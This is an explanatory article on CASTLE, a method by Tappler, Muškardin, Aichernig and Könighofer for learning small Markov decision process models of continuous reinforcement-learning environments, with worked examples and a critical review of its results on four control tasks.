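# Learning finite models of continuous, random environments: the CASTLE method of Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and Könighofer

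## Why learn a finite model of an agent's environment

CASTLE, short for Clustering-based Activated Passive Automata Learning, is a method for learning a small finite model of the environment in which a reinforcement learning agent acts. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network chooses the actions. CASTLE is designed for environments whose states are lists of real numbers, such as positions and velocities, and whose behaviour is partly random and not known in advance.

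Martin Tappler, Edi Muškardin, Bernhard Aichernig and Bettina Könighofer introduced the method in a June 2023 preprint, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*. An extended version, subtitled "With an Application to Deep RL Testing", appeared in Toronto in May 2024 at ICST, an IEEE conference on software testing. This version adds a procedure for comparing two trained agents.

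Both versions start from the problem that a deep RL agent can perform well while nobody can say why it picks a particular action or where it will fail. Its decision rule is encoded in a network's weights, and inspecting them doesn't explain its choices. Running the agent many times gives an average score, but an average can hide rare failures, and a run shows only what followed from the actions the agent took. Tappler and colleagues argue that this opacity limits the acceptance of such systems in autonomous mobility, medicine and finance.

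Tappler et al. model the agent's environment rather than its neural network. With a finite model of the environment, an analyst can calculate how likely each action in each state is to lead to success, and compare the agent's choice with the alternatives. This is a limited kind of explanation, since it can show that an agent accelerated when braking was more likely to succeed, but not what in the network made it accelerate.

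Aichernig, the third author, links the paper to earlier research on learning models of software. He was the main supervisor of Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), which has a chapter on CASTLE. He is also a co-author of AALpy, the software library CASTLE uses for learning. CASTLE's second phase, model refinement, builds on a 2017 paper he wrote with Tappler about checking which outcomes a random system can reach when its inner workings are unknown. According to the thesis, Muškardin wrote most of the code for the algorithm and all of the code for comparing agents.

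At the time, Aichernig worked at Graz University of Technology, which all four authors gave as an affiliation. In *New Position at JKU*, Aichernig (2025) announced that he had started on 1 April 2025 as Professor of Formal Methods at Johannes Kepler University Linz, where he heads the Institute of Formal Models and Verification. His profile for FM 2026, a formal methods conference held in Tokyo in May 2026, lists the same post.

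### Markov decision processes

An environment is the system an agent acts in. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to the next state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of its states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this mathematically. It consists of a set of states S, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a set of actions A, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a)(s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which is not part of the MDP.

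Muškardin uses a faulty coffee machine as an example. It has three states, labelled "init", "beep" and "coffee", and two actions, inserting a coin and pressing the button. A coin moves the machine from "init" to "beep". Pressing the button in "beep" produces coffee with probability 0.9 and resets the machine to "init" with probability 0.1. Pressing the button in "init" changes nothing.

The coffee machine is also a deterministic labelled MDP, the type of model that CASTLE learns. Such a model has finitely many states, a single starting state and a label L(s) on each state s. It must also satisfy one condition: if P(s, a)(s′) > 0 and P(s, a)(s″) > 0, then s′ = s″ or L(s′) ≠ L(s″). Outcomes are still random, but the current state, the action and the next label together determine the next state. Someone who presses the button after the beep does not know what will happen, but can tell from the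 label "coffee" exactly which state the machine is in. The condition would fail if one press could lead to either of two different states labelled "coffee". When it holds, we can reconstruct the whole path through the model from a record of actions and labels.

### What a finite model makes computable

Probabilistic model checking uses a finite model to compute exactly how likely an event is and which actions maximise or minimise that likelihood. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) defines the maximum and minimum likelihoods as the highest and lowest probabilities of the event over all policies.

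In the coffee machine example, let x be the highest probability of eventually getting coffee from "init". The best plan is to insert a coin and press the button, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads back to the start. So x = 0.9 + 0.1x, which gives x = 1, meaning that a customer with enough coins eventually gets coffee. The lowest probability is 0, since a policy may never insert a coin. If the customer has only two actions, the maximum drops to 0.9, and with four actions it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A model checker solves systems of such equations for models far too large to solve by hand, and the actions that attain the maximum form a policy. CASTLE uses an existing model checker, PRISM, to find the actions that maximise the probability of reaching a goal state.

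A model checker's answers are exact only for the model it is given. If the learned model assigns an event a probability of 0.9 and the probability in the real machine is 0.6, the checker will compute a precise but wrong answer. Tappler and colleagues aim for a model accurate enough that a policy that solves the task in the model also solves it in the environment. A model could meet that standard even if some of its probabilities were far off, so success at the task doesn't show that every number the checker returns is correct.

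One can also estimate how likely an event is without a model, by counting how often it occurred in the recorded runs. Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches. Counting has trouble with questions that have no time limit, because every recorded run is finite. A learned model combines evidence from different runs, and they found that this smoothing can prevent overfitting, though in some cases it made the estimates less accurate than plain counting. The clearer advantage of a model was that it saved computing time when there were many questions to answer, since it has to be learned only once. This matters for examining an agent's decisions state by state, which involves a great many questions.

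### How IOALERGIA learns a model from traces

Passive automata learning builds a finite-state model from recorded traces, without choosing which new traces to collect. CASTLE uses the passive algorithm IOALERGIA, which Mao and colleagues developed by adding actions to an older algorithm, ALERGIA. IOALERGIA learns the model's states and transitions, as well as its probabilities, from traces in which labels and actions alternate.

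The algorithm first arranges the traces in a tree. Traces that begin the same way share a branch until they differ, and each edge is labeled with the number of traces that followed it. Dividing these counts by their totals would turn the tree into an MDP, but this MDP would be useless because it could only reproduce the recorded traces. It would also have no loops, so it would end where the longest trace ended.

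The remaining step is to decide which nodes of the tree represent the same state. The algorithm keeps a set of accepted states, which at first contains only the root, and compares each node directly below them with the accepted states. It merges the node with a compatible state if it finds one, and otherwise adds the node to the set. It stops when no nodes remain to compare.

Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, if the same actions lead to similar frequencies of next labels, and if their successors are, pair by pair, compatible as well. "Similar" has an exact meaning. Suppose that the traces contain an action n₁ times at the first node, and that a certain label followed f₁ times; n₂ and f₂ are the corresponding counts at the second node. The frequencies pass if

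|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. Smaller values of the parameter ε make the test more lenient. Tappler and colleagues used ε = 0.005.

For example, if coffee followed 60 of 100 button presses at one node and 20 of 50 at another, the frequencies are 0.60 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20. The bound is (0.100 + 0.141) × 1.731, or about 0.42, so the nodes pass the test. With the same frequencies but a hundred times as much data (6,000 of 10,000 and 2,000 of 5,000), the bound shrinks to about 0.04. The difference of 0.20 now exceeds the bound, so the nodes are not merged.

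So a merge means only that the data did not justify keeping two nodes separate, which is weaker than evidence that they are the same. If an action never occurred at one of the nodes, it passes the test automatically. The amount of data also matters much more than ε, because ε enters the formula only through the square root of a logarithm. Raising ε tenfold, to 0.05, lowers the bound in the first example only from 0.42 to 0.33. Tappler and colleagues likewise tried other values and saw minimal effect on the quality of their models.

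Merging two nodes redirects the edge into the second node so that it leads to the first, then folds the second node's subtree into the first's and adds up the counts. In the example with 100 and 50 presses, the merged state has 80 coffees in 150 presses. Merging also creates loops. Pressing the button in "init" adds a new node to the tree, also labeled "init". When that node merges with the root, the edge between them becomes a loop, and the model covers any number of idle presses.

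Finally, the algorithm divides each count by the total for its state and action to estimate a probability. The merged state above gets a probability of 80/150, about 0.53, for coffee. In Muškardin's run on the faulty coffee machine, the learned model has the right three states. Its probability of coffee after a coin is about 0.86 instead of the true 0.9, because six of the seven presses in the data produced coffee.

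All the compatibility tests use the counts in the original tree, even after merges have produced larger totals. Mao and colleagues explain that the tests assume independent samples, and that pooling two samples after they have passed a similarity test breaks this assumption. They also tried pooling and found only minor differences. Using the original counts allowed them to prove that the learned model, and the probabilities a model checker computes from it, converge to the true ones as the data grow. The proof assumes that a finite system of the right type generated the data, which is not guaranteed for a control task with real-valued states.

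CASTLE runs IOALERGIA through AALpy, an open-source Python library. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) rebuilt the library's state-merging algorithms on a common core. A user now specifies little more than the compatibility test, and IOALERGIA takes fewer than twenty lines of code once a function for the Hoeffding test exists. This generality makes the code slower. On a standard set of learning problems, their version of a simpler merging algorithm took about seven times as long as the one in LearnLib, a comparable Java library.

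Von Berg and Aichernig also used IOALERGIA to learn a model of a faulty car alarm from 200 traces, each 10 to 20 steps long. The model was one state off because the algorithm merged states too readily, which they call a known problem when data are scarce. Adding a rule that kept physically different situations apart, such as a locked and an unlocked car, brought the result closer to the true model, but the faulty armed state was still merged with the working armed state.

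### Why raw measurements defeat the algorithm

IOALERGIA needs labels that recur. A coffee machine shows "beep" thousands of times, and each occurrence adds evidence about what follows a beep. A simulated vehicle may be at position 0.41372 with velocity 0.02618 only once. If the label is the full list of measurements, no two nodes have the same label, and every comparison fails at the first condition. No nodes merge, so the model is just the original tree, and each recorded outcome gets probability 1 because it occurred once in one attempt. A new episode would almost immediately produce measurements that the model doesn't contain.

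In the four control tasks that Tappler and colleagues studied, every environment state in the data occurred exactly once. Learning directly from these states would have produced models with between 210,000 and 560,000 states, one for each recorded time step.

Some earlier methods learn hybrid automata, which combine a finite set of modes with quantities that change continuously within each mode. A thermostat, for example, is either on or off, and the room's temperature changes continuously in both modes. Most analyses of hybrid automata are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Using them would have meant giving up the exact calculations that motivated learning a model. Other methods learn automata with infinitely many states, but they require restrictive assumptions about how the environment can behave.

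A third approach divides the real numbers into intervals and learns a deterministic automaton over them. Aichernig and Tappler had worked on such an approach in 2019. Tappler et al. say that it leads to an explosion in the number of states because the automaton is deterministic, allowing only one outcome for each state and action. Two situations that fall into the same intervals may still develop differently after the same action, and the learner can account for this only by repeatedly splitting the state. An MDP can keep the single state and record both outcomes with their probabilities.

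To get labels that recur, CASTLE groups nearby environment states into clusters and gives IOALERGIA the cluster as the label. The grouping discards detail, so the first model is likely to be inaccurate. CASTLE then collects new trajectories to improve it.

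## How CASTLE builds its model: the Mountain Car example

Mountain Car is a standard reinforcement learning task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. Tappler and colleagues illustrate CASTLE with the version from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. The environment's state is the car's position x and velocity v. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. Each episode starts with the car at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. The episode succeeds if the car reaches position 0.5 within 200 steps and fails otherwise.

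Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the task's page in the documentation of Gym's successor, gives the equations of motion:

v′ = v + 0.001·u − 0.0025·cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

Here u is −1 for accelerating left, 0 for doing nothing and 1 for accelerating right, and the cosine term is gravity. The bottom of the valley is at about −0.52. Between about −0.39 and 0.39, gravity pulls the car left harder than the engine can push it right, so a car that starts near the bottom and only accelerates right will stall and roll back. The agent first has to reverse up the left slope to gather speed.

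In Mountain Car, only the starting position is random. After that, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so any other randomness in the learned model must come from information that CASTLE has discarded.

CASTLE builds its model from trajectories of an existing agent, such as episodes saved while training a deep RL agent, and doesn't use the equations. The agent may be mediocre, but some of its episodes must succeed. Otherwise the learned model would have no goal state and every action would have a success probability of 0, so the second phase would have no basis for choosing between actions. CASTLE therefore needs another method to find a first solution, and in Mountain Car an agent is unlikely to find one by chance.

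### Reducing the number of variables

The first phase turns the trajectories into traces with recurring labels, from which IOALERGIA can learn. It begins with an optional step, dimensionality reduction, which replaces a long list of measurements with a shorter one. A common technique is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the recorded states vary most. Tappler and colleagues allow it but propose using the recorded actions to guide the reduction. They argue that, for control tasks, a reduction loses little information if the shorter list predicts the agent's actions as accurately as the full one.

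Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) automates this by computing weighted sums of the measurements that best separate the states in which the agent took different actions. CASTLE keeps the d sums that separate them best. LDA produces at most one less sum than the number of actions, so in a task with eight measurements and four actions, each state is reduced to at most three numbers.

In the alternative, partly manual method, someone who knows the task chooses d features and trains small decision trees, which predict the agent's action through a series of yes-or-no questions. If trees that use only the chosen features are about as accurate as trees that use all the measurements, the features are considered sufficient.

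Both techniques test what the agent's choices depended on, which may differ from what the environment's behaviour depends on. If an agent ignored the wind, wind speed would not help predict its actions, so CASTLE could drop wind speed even though the wind affects where the vehicle goes. A reduction chosen this way suits the demonstrating agent better than an agent that reacts to other things.

CASTLE skips the step for Mountain Car because there are only two variables, position and velocity, and both matter. For example, if two cars are at position −0.1, moving right at velocities 0.028 and 0.037, and both keep accelerating right, then according to the equations the slower car stalls near position 0.16 and rolls back, while the faster one reaches the goal in 28 steps.

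### From measurements to labels

CASTLE next scales each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If necessary, it first applies a power transformation to make a lopsided distribution more symmetric. Scaling matters because the next step groups states by distance. In Mountain Car, position can vary by 1.8 units and velocity by only 0.14. Without scaling, the groups would depend almost entirely on position, and the two cars above would count as nearly identical.

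CASTLE groups the states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Tappler and colleagues chose k-means because it is efficient and because a state's distances to the centres measure how well it fits each cluster, which the second phase needs. In their illustration, k is 16.

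Each state in a trajectory then gets a set of labels. The first state gets only the label "init", and every later state gets the name of its cluster, such as c₁. A state at the goal also gets the label "goal", and a state in which the episode fails gets the label "bad". An analyst who knows more about the task can add further labels, for instance to mark dangerous situations. A successful Mountain Car episode might become this trace:

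{init} · left · {c₁} · right · {c₁} · … · right · {c₁₅, goal}

CASTLE uses the "init" label because a deterministic labelled MDP has a single starting state, while the car starts anywhere in an interval. It ignores the actual starting position and represents the randomness in the probabilities of the first transitions. If accelerating left at the start took the car to c₁ in 70% of the episodes and to c₂ in the rest, the model gets those two transitions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A policy computed from the model therefore always begins with the same action, wherever the car starts.

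The "bad" label depends on time, which the car's measurements don't include. The same position and velocity can get the label {c₄} at step 90 and {c₄, bad} at step 200. In the learned model, running out of time therefore looks like a random event that sometimes follows an ordinary action.

The actions do not need to be grouped, because CASTLE assumes there are finitely many. Gymnasium also offers a Mountain Car with continuous actions, where real-valued accelerations would recur as rarely as real-valued positions. CASTLE could not handle that version unless someone first grouped the actions too.

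### Why the model has more states than clusters

IOALERGIA then learns a deterministic labelled MDP from the traces. Muškardin reports that with 16 clusters, the Mountain Car models usually had 28 to 52 states, depending on the traces and clusters.

Some of the extra states follow from the labels. The starting state belongs to no cluster, and a state with the labels {c₁₅, goal} can't be the same as one with the label {c₁₅} alone. The others arise because IOALERGIA gives situations in the same cluster separate states if their futures differ enough to fail its merge test. The slow car and the fast car at position −0.1 could easily fall into the same cluster. If the fast car had come down from higher up the left slope, its trace would have passed through different clusters. The tree of traces would then contain separate nodes for the two cars, and with enough data IOALERGIA would find that one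 node leads to the goal much more often. So a state of the model can represent a cluster together with some information about how the car got there.

Muškardin explains this more generally when discussing another use of IOALERGIA. Abstraction makes an environment non-deterministic, in the sense that one action can lead to different situations with the same label. A deterministic labelled MDP cannot represent this directly, so the learner needs extra states to encode the information in the history of labels. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) likewise notes that when the true system is not deterministic, IOALERGIA can learn only a deterministic approximation, which often has more states.

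Splitting can use only the information in earlier labels and actions. If the slow car and the fast car passed through the same clusters and took the same actions, no amount of data will separate them, and the model will give both the same mixture of outcomes. No theorem bounds the resulting error in CASTLE's probabilities.

Other methods do come with a bound. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, trained neural networks to map the states of an unknown continuous environment to a finite set, and to translate an existing policy into one that works on that set. Their guarantee uses two quantities. L_R is the average error in the model's rewards, and L_P is the average distance between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. On average, the behaviour of an environment state and that of its discrete counterpart differ by at most

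(L_R + γ·L_P) / (1 − γ),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that gives later events less weight. One can estimate both losses from sampled runs with a chosen level of confidence.

If both losses are 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 0.19, which is informative, but a goal that the car reaches after 100 steps then has a weight of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 1.99, which is useless for probabilities because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Delgrange and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, a mapping that preserves labels, and an ergodic environment, which roughly means one that keeps returning to the same states. Their estimates hold for one policy at a time, whereas CASTLE is meant to compare an agent's actions with alternatives. Still, their method lets users measure how far to trust the model, while CASTLE's users have to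 judge the model by whether its policies work.

### Computing a policy and its weak points

The second phase is model refinement, which Tappler and colleagues call fine-tuning. In each round, CASTLE computes a policy from the current model, runs it in the real environment, and learns a new model from all the trajectories collected so far.

The policy comes from probabilistic model checking. For each state s of the model and each action a, the model checker PRISM computes p(s, a), the highest probability of eventually reaching a goal state if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. In each state, the policy picks the action with the highest p(s, a). This is a reachability objective, so it depends only on whether the car reaches the goal and not on the rewards.

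The objective has no time limit. In a model with loops and no way to fail, the car could keep trying until it succeeded, so many poor actions would get a success probability of 1, as in the coffee machine example with unlimited coins. The "bad" states counteract this. Timeouts end some of the recorded episodes, so a slow route through the model is more likely to end in a bad state.

A policy that is optimal in the first model can still fail in the environment. One reason is that the demonstrating agent saw the exact velocity, while the model has only clusters. Suppose that in one cluster the agent accelerated right only when the car was fast enough to get over the slope, and turned back otherwise. Accelerating right might then have led uphill in 18 of 20 cases, giving an estimated probability of 0.90. Much of this success is due to the car's speed, but in the model it appears as an effect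 of the action. If IOALERGIA has not split the cluster, the computed policy will accelerate right even when the car is slow.

Running the policy exposes the mistake. If only 10 of 40 new attempts lead uphill, the combined estimate falls to 28 out of 60, or 0.47, and another action may rank higher in the next round. The new traces may also give IOALERGIA enough evidence to split the state.

### Tracking a belief

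The policy assigns actions to the model's states, so to run it, CASTLE has to determine which state the car is in. The environment returns only a position and a velocity, and the cluster these values fall into isn't enough to identify the state, because several states can share a cluster.

In an accurate model, the previous state, the action and the new cluster would determine the current state. In an inaccurate model, the previous state may have no successor in that cluster, because no recorded car went there after that action. A method that tracked a single state could not then identify the current one. Tappler and colleagues expect this especially in the early rounds.

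CASTLE therefore keeps a belief B, which gives each state s of the model a probability B(s). The idea comes from partially observable MDPs, in which an agent gets clues about the current state but can't observe it directly. Keeping a belief is also the main change from the 2017 method by Aichernig and Tappler, which used only discrete observations, with no underlying measurements.

At the start of an episode, the "init" state has a belief of 1. Each step then proceeds as follows:

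1. Add up the belief of all states for which the policy picks the same action, and draw an action with these totals as probabilities. If states with a total belief of 0.7 call for "right" and the rest for "left", the car accelerates right with probability 0.7.
2. Take the action and measure the distance from the car's new environment state to every cluster centre, using the reduced and scaled variables.
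3. Fit a normal distribution to these distances, using their mean and standard deviation. Let F(d) be the share of this distribution that lies below the distance d.
4. For every state s in the belief and every successor s′ that the model allows after the action, add B(s) · (1 − F(d)) to the new belief in s′, where d is the distance to the centre of the cluster of s′.
5. Keep a fixed number of the largest entries and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

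For example, suppose there are four clusters, with centres at distances 0.2, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 from the car's new state. These distances have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.59. The belief is 0.5 in each of two states, and the action leads from one to a state in the first cluster and from the other to a state in the second. F(0.2) is about 0.06 and F(1.0) about 0.43, so the weights are 0.94 and 0.57. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.47 and 0.28, and dividing by their sum gives a new belief of about 0.62 and 0.38.

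The car is five times as far from the second centre as from the first, yet the second state still gets more than a third of the belief. These weights distinguish close clusters from distant ones much better than they distinguish close clusters from each other. With many clusters, most centres are far away. If the mean distance were 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, centres at distances 0.1 and 0.3 would get almost equal weights, 0.997 and 0.992. Tappler and colleagues justify the normal distribution only by saying that it fitted the distances well in practice.

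The update uses the model's transitions to decide which successors are possible but, unlike a standard belief update, leaves out their learned probabilities. Suppose both successors in the example came from a single state, with learned probabilities of 0.05 for the first and 0.95 for the second. A standard update would multiply these by the weights, giving a belief of about 0.08 and 0.92, in favour of the cluster whose centre is farther from the car. CASTLE's update would still give 0.62 and 0.38. Tappler and colleagues leave the probabilities out so that the update relies only on actual information from the environment. This is reasonable while the probabilities are unreliable, but the update still doesn't use them as they improve.

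### Learning again and stopping

After running a set number of episodes, CASTLE converts the new trajectories into traces, adds them to the old ones and runs IOALERGIA on all of them. The clusters stay as they were in the first phase, so refinement can change the model's states, transitions and probabilities, but it cannot move the border of a cluster that mixes slow and fast cars.

The rounds end after a fixed number, or once the policy has reached the goal a specified number of times within one round.

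Most of the new data come from the states the policy takes the car through. If an action looks better than it is, the policy tends to try it, and the new data correct the error. An action that looks worse than it is may never be tried again, because the sampling procedure has no separate step for trying actions at random. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), who introduced IOALERGIA in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, require data from a "fair" policy, one that would choose every action infinitely often if it ran forever. CASTLE's trajectories come from a trained agent and from policies that aim for the goal, so they might not meet this condition. In Mountain Car, the model may describe the swing up the left slope and the run to the goal well, but be based on little data about what would happen if the car braked halfway.

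## How well the learned models solve four control tasks

Mountain Car has no true finite model to compare a learned one with, so Tappler and colleagues tested CASTLE indirectly, by computing policies from the learned models and running them in the real environments. Each policy uses only the model's information about the task, so if the policy succeeds, the model must have captured what the task requires. The test covers only the parts of the model that the policy passes through.

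Besides Mountain Car, they used three other standard tasks from OpenAI Gym. In Acrobot, the agent drives the joint between two hanging links until the lower one swings up to a target height. In Lunar Lander, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land on a pad. In Cartpole, it pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright.

For each task, Tappler and colleagues downloaded a pretrained deep RL agent from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and recorded 2,500 of its episodes. CASTLE then refined its model over 25 rounds (15 in Cartpole) of 50 episodes each. The belief covered at most four states, and changing this limit made little difference. They repeated every experiment five times on a laptop, and a run took 60 to 90 minutes on average.

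Tappler and colleagues based the number of episodes on Mountain Car, where the agent had trained for a million steps, or at least 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. They took half of that for the demonstrations and half again for refinement.

| Task | State variables | Reduction | Clusters | Model states | Recorded steps | Reward of best policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | Hand-chosen | 256 | 472 | 210,000 | −113 ± 41 | 42% in 100 steps, 82% in 130 |
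| Acrobot | 6 | Automatic (LDA) | 256 | 482 | 210,000 | −156 ± 63 | 4% in 100 steps, 35% in 130 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | Hand-chosen | 512 or 1,024 | 1,122 | 560,000 | 213 ± 80 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | Automatic (LDA) | 512 or 1,024 | 1,100 | 560,000 | 103 ± 138 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | 2 | None | 256 | 363 | 300,000 | −136 ± 28 | 42% (criterion unclear) |
| Cartpole | 4 | None | 128 | 213 | 500,000 | 195 ± 18 | 88% |

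In Acrobot and Mountain Car, the agent loses a point per step, so a reward of −113 means the task took about 113 steps. In Cartpole, it earns a point for every step the pole stays up.

The rewards are those of the best policy in each experiment, which can make the method look better than it is. Suppose that 25 Lunar Lander policies were equally good, and that each was scored by its average reward over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 80 between episodes. The highest of the 25 averages would typically be about 22 points above the true mean by chance. Tappler and colleagues don't say whether they ran the best policies again on new episodes.

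### Model size

CASTLE's models have one state for every 450 to 2,300 recorded steps, whereas learning directly from the recordings would have given one state per step. They are small enough for a model checker, but nobody could read a model with 1,122 states and numbered clusters as labels from start to finish. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) treats turning an environment's MDP into one that people can read as a distinct way of explaining an agent's policy. Far more of the surveyed work, 88 papers, makes the policy itself readable, for example as a decision tree. CASTLE's models fit the environment category only loosely, since an analyst has to query them through a tool.

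For Lunar Lander, the preprint reports 512 clusters and Muškardin reports 1,024, though the model sizes and rewards are the same. If there were 512 clusters, IOALERGIA added about 600 states by distinguishing situations within clusters. If there were 1,024, it added at most 100, and more than 90% of the clusters each correspond to a single state. The larger number is probably right, because a chart from Muškardin's later experiment, which reused the model with automatic reduction, includes a cluster numbered 970.

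### Hand-chosen and automatic features

The hand-chosen features raised the success rate from 35% to 81% in Lunar Lander and from 4% to 42% in Acrobot, the two tasks where CASTLE reduced the number of variables. The models were almost the same size, so the difference must come from which situations the clusters separated.

The choice of features matters so much because an unhelpful feature reduces the resolution of the useful ones. In Mountain Car, 256 clusters are roughly equivalent to dividing each of the two variables into 16 intervals. In Lunar Lander, 1,024 clusters would give little more than two intervals for each of the eight variables, but they give about ten for each of three features. The clusters are finer than this in practice, because real trajectories fill only a small part of the possible space and k-means puts its centres where the data are, but unhelpful features still reduce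 the resolution.

LDA, the automatic method, can only form weighted sums of the measurements, which for Acrobot are the sines and cosines of the two joint angles and the two angular velocities. The height of the lower link's tip depends on products of the sines and cosines, so no weighted sum can express it. Muškardin tried arithmetic combinations of the original measurements, which can include such products. This took a few hours and required some knowledge of the tasks.

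This explanation is plausible but untested. The automatic versions also applied a power transformation, which the table of results doesn't list for the hand-chosen ones, so the two kinds of version may differ in two ways at once.

Hand-chosen features also gave good policies early. Acrobot needed four rounds of refinement, or 200 episodes, and Lunar Lander needed eight.

### The number of clusters

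Tappler and colleagues first used the elbow method to estimate that about 128 clusters would be suitable. Beyond roughly that number, adding clusters does little to reduce the distance between states and their cluster centres. But in the experiments, more clusters gave better policies. In Mountain Car, 256 clusters worked better than 128 or 64, and in Cartpole, 128 worked better than 64 or 32.

More clusters separate more situations, such as the slow and the fast car from the previous section, but learning takes longer and each cluster contains less data. With 300,000 recorded steps, 64 clusters contain about 4,700 states each on average, and 256 contain about 1,200. Adding clusters must eventually make the results worse, because with one cluster per recorded state IOALERGIA has nothing to merge. In both tasks the largest number of clusters plotted gave the best results, so the experiments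 didn't reach that point, and a still larger number might have done better.

Tappler et al. say they chose the final settings using the number of state variables as an estimate of each task's difficulty. This doesn't fit all four tasks, because Mountain Car has two variables and was given 256 clusters, while Cartpole has four and was given 128.

### Success rate and reward

CASTLE's policies maximise the probability of eventually reaching the goal, whereas deep RL agents maximise reward. Suppose one Mountain Car policy always reaches the top in 190 steps, and another takes 110 steps but runs out of time in 5% of episodes. The second has the higher average reward, −114.5 against −190, but the first ranks higher by CASTLE's objective because it always reaches the top.

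Tappler and colleagues use this to explain why their policies often earned less than deep RL agents. The explanation fits Mountain Car, where their best policy averaged −136 and the demonstrating agent −110. It also fits Acrobot, where the demonstrations averaged 84 steps and the best policy about 113. Acrobot counts as solved if the policy reaches the target within 100 steps, but CASTLE's objective does not favour 100 steps over 130. They therefore call the success rates of 42% and 4% remarkable.

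In Cartpole the two objectives are nearly the same, because the reward counts the steps before the pole falls. The policy did reach the average reward of 195 that counts as solving the task. Each demonstration lasted close to the 200 steps that make a perfect score in Muškardin's tests. The demonstrating agent therefore seldom or never dropped the pole, so CASTLE must have learned what makes the pole fall mostly from its own episodes.

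In Lunar Lander, landing is the goal, so the policy maximises the success rate itself, yet with automatic reduction it landed in only 35% of episodes. The difference in objectives therefore can't explain this weak result, and an inaccurate model or belief is the likelier cause. One could check this by comparing the success probability that PRISM computes at the starting state with the share of episodes that succeed. If PRISM computed 0.95, for example, the model would be far too optimistic. Tappler and colleagues don't report this comparison, although it would need no further experiments.

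Mountain Car's success rate of 42% is hard to interpret because neither the preprint nor the thesis defines it. If it were the share of episodes in which the car reached the top, the other 58% would have ended with a reward of −200, and the successful episodes would have had to average about 48 steps to bring the overall average to −136. This is hardly possible, since the demonstrating agent needed 110 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 19. The figure is probably the share of episodes that met a stricter target, perhaps the demonstrating agent's average. According to the preprint, the policies "easily complete this task", while the thesis uses the weaker phrase "quite consistently".

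In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Tappler and colleagues write that the models are precise enough for policies that "solve the respective control tasks". The results support this for Cartpole, but the claim is generous for Acrobot, where even the better policy missed the 100-step target more than half the time.

### Comparison with pretrained agents

In Lunar Lander, CASTLE's policy based on hand-chosen features earned an average reward of 213 ± 80. Of three downloaded deep RL agents, trained with the standard algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C, only the PPO agent earned more. The developer who posts as araffin reports in *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2* that this agent averaged 233.56 ± 53.89 after a million training steps. CASTLE's result is close to that, which is impressive for a policy that ignores rewards.

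However, the ranking depends on the choice of agents. Hugging Face's *DQN Agent playing LunarLander-v2* reports an average of 280.22 ± 13.03 for another agent. Muškardin used this agent in a later experiment, along with a PPO agent that averaged 283.49. His bibliography dates both to mid-2022, a year before the preprint, and both score about 70 points more than CASTLE's policy. The result therefore shows that a model with about 1,100 states can support a competent landing policy, but it does not show that such a policy can match the best neural networks available at the time.

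Tappler and colleagues also describe both of their Lunar Lander policies as safe, because they don't crash. When a policy fails to land, they write, the spacecraft hovers near the pad. Hovering would make sense for a policy that maximises the chance of eventually landing, since it keeps the goal within reach and, in a model that doesn't track time, the delay barely reduces that chance. But the safety claim rests on visual inspection, and they don't give the number of episodes they watched or a count of crashes. If they had watched 20 failed landings without seeing a crash, crashes could still make up as many as 14% of failures, at the 95% confidence level.

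### How much data CASTLE needs

According to the preprint, CASTLE needs about as much data as deep RL. In its example, Mountain Car, CASTLE used 300,000 steps of demonstrations and 190,000 steps of refinement, together about half of the million steps used to train the deep RL agent.

But the demonstrations came from that same agent. Anyone starting from nothing would first have to train it, which brings the total to 1.49 million steps. The lower figure applies to someone who already has a trained agent and wants a model for analysing it, which is CASTLE's main purpose, but it doesn't show that CASTLE takes fewer steps to solve the task. The method allows episodes to be saved during an agent's training, which would avoid most of the extra steps, but the experiments used finished agents.

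CASTLE collected 1,250 additional episodes in total, in 25 rounds of 50, but both accounts also give this as the number "per refinement iteration". The number of steps confirms that it is the total, because 190,000 steps over 1,250 episodes is 152 per episode, a plausible average in a task that allows 200. With 1,250 episodes in every round, refinement would have taken nearly five million steps.

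### Beyond small tasks

The four tasks have only two to eight state variables and a few actions. They also contain little randomness. In Mountain Car, Acrobot and Cartpole, chance affects only how an episode starts, so most of the uncertainty in the learned models comes from the clustering. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well CASTLE would work in an environment that is unpredictable at every step, or in one with dozens of variables.

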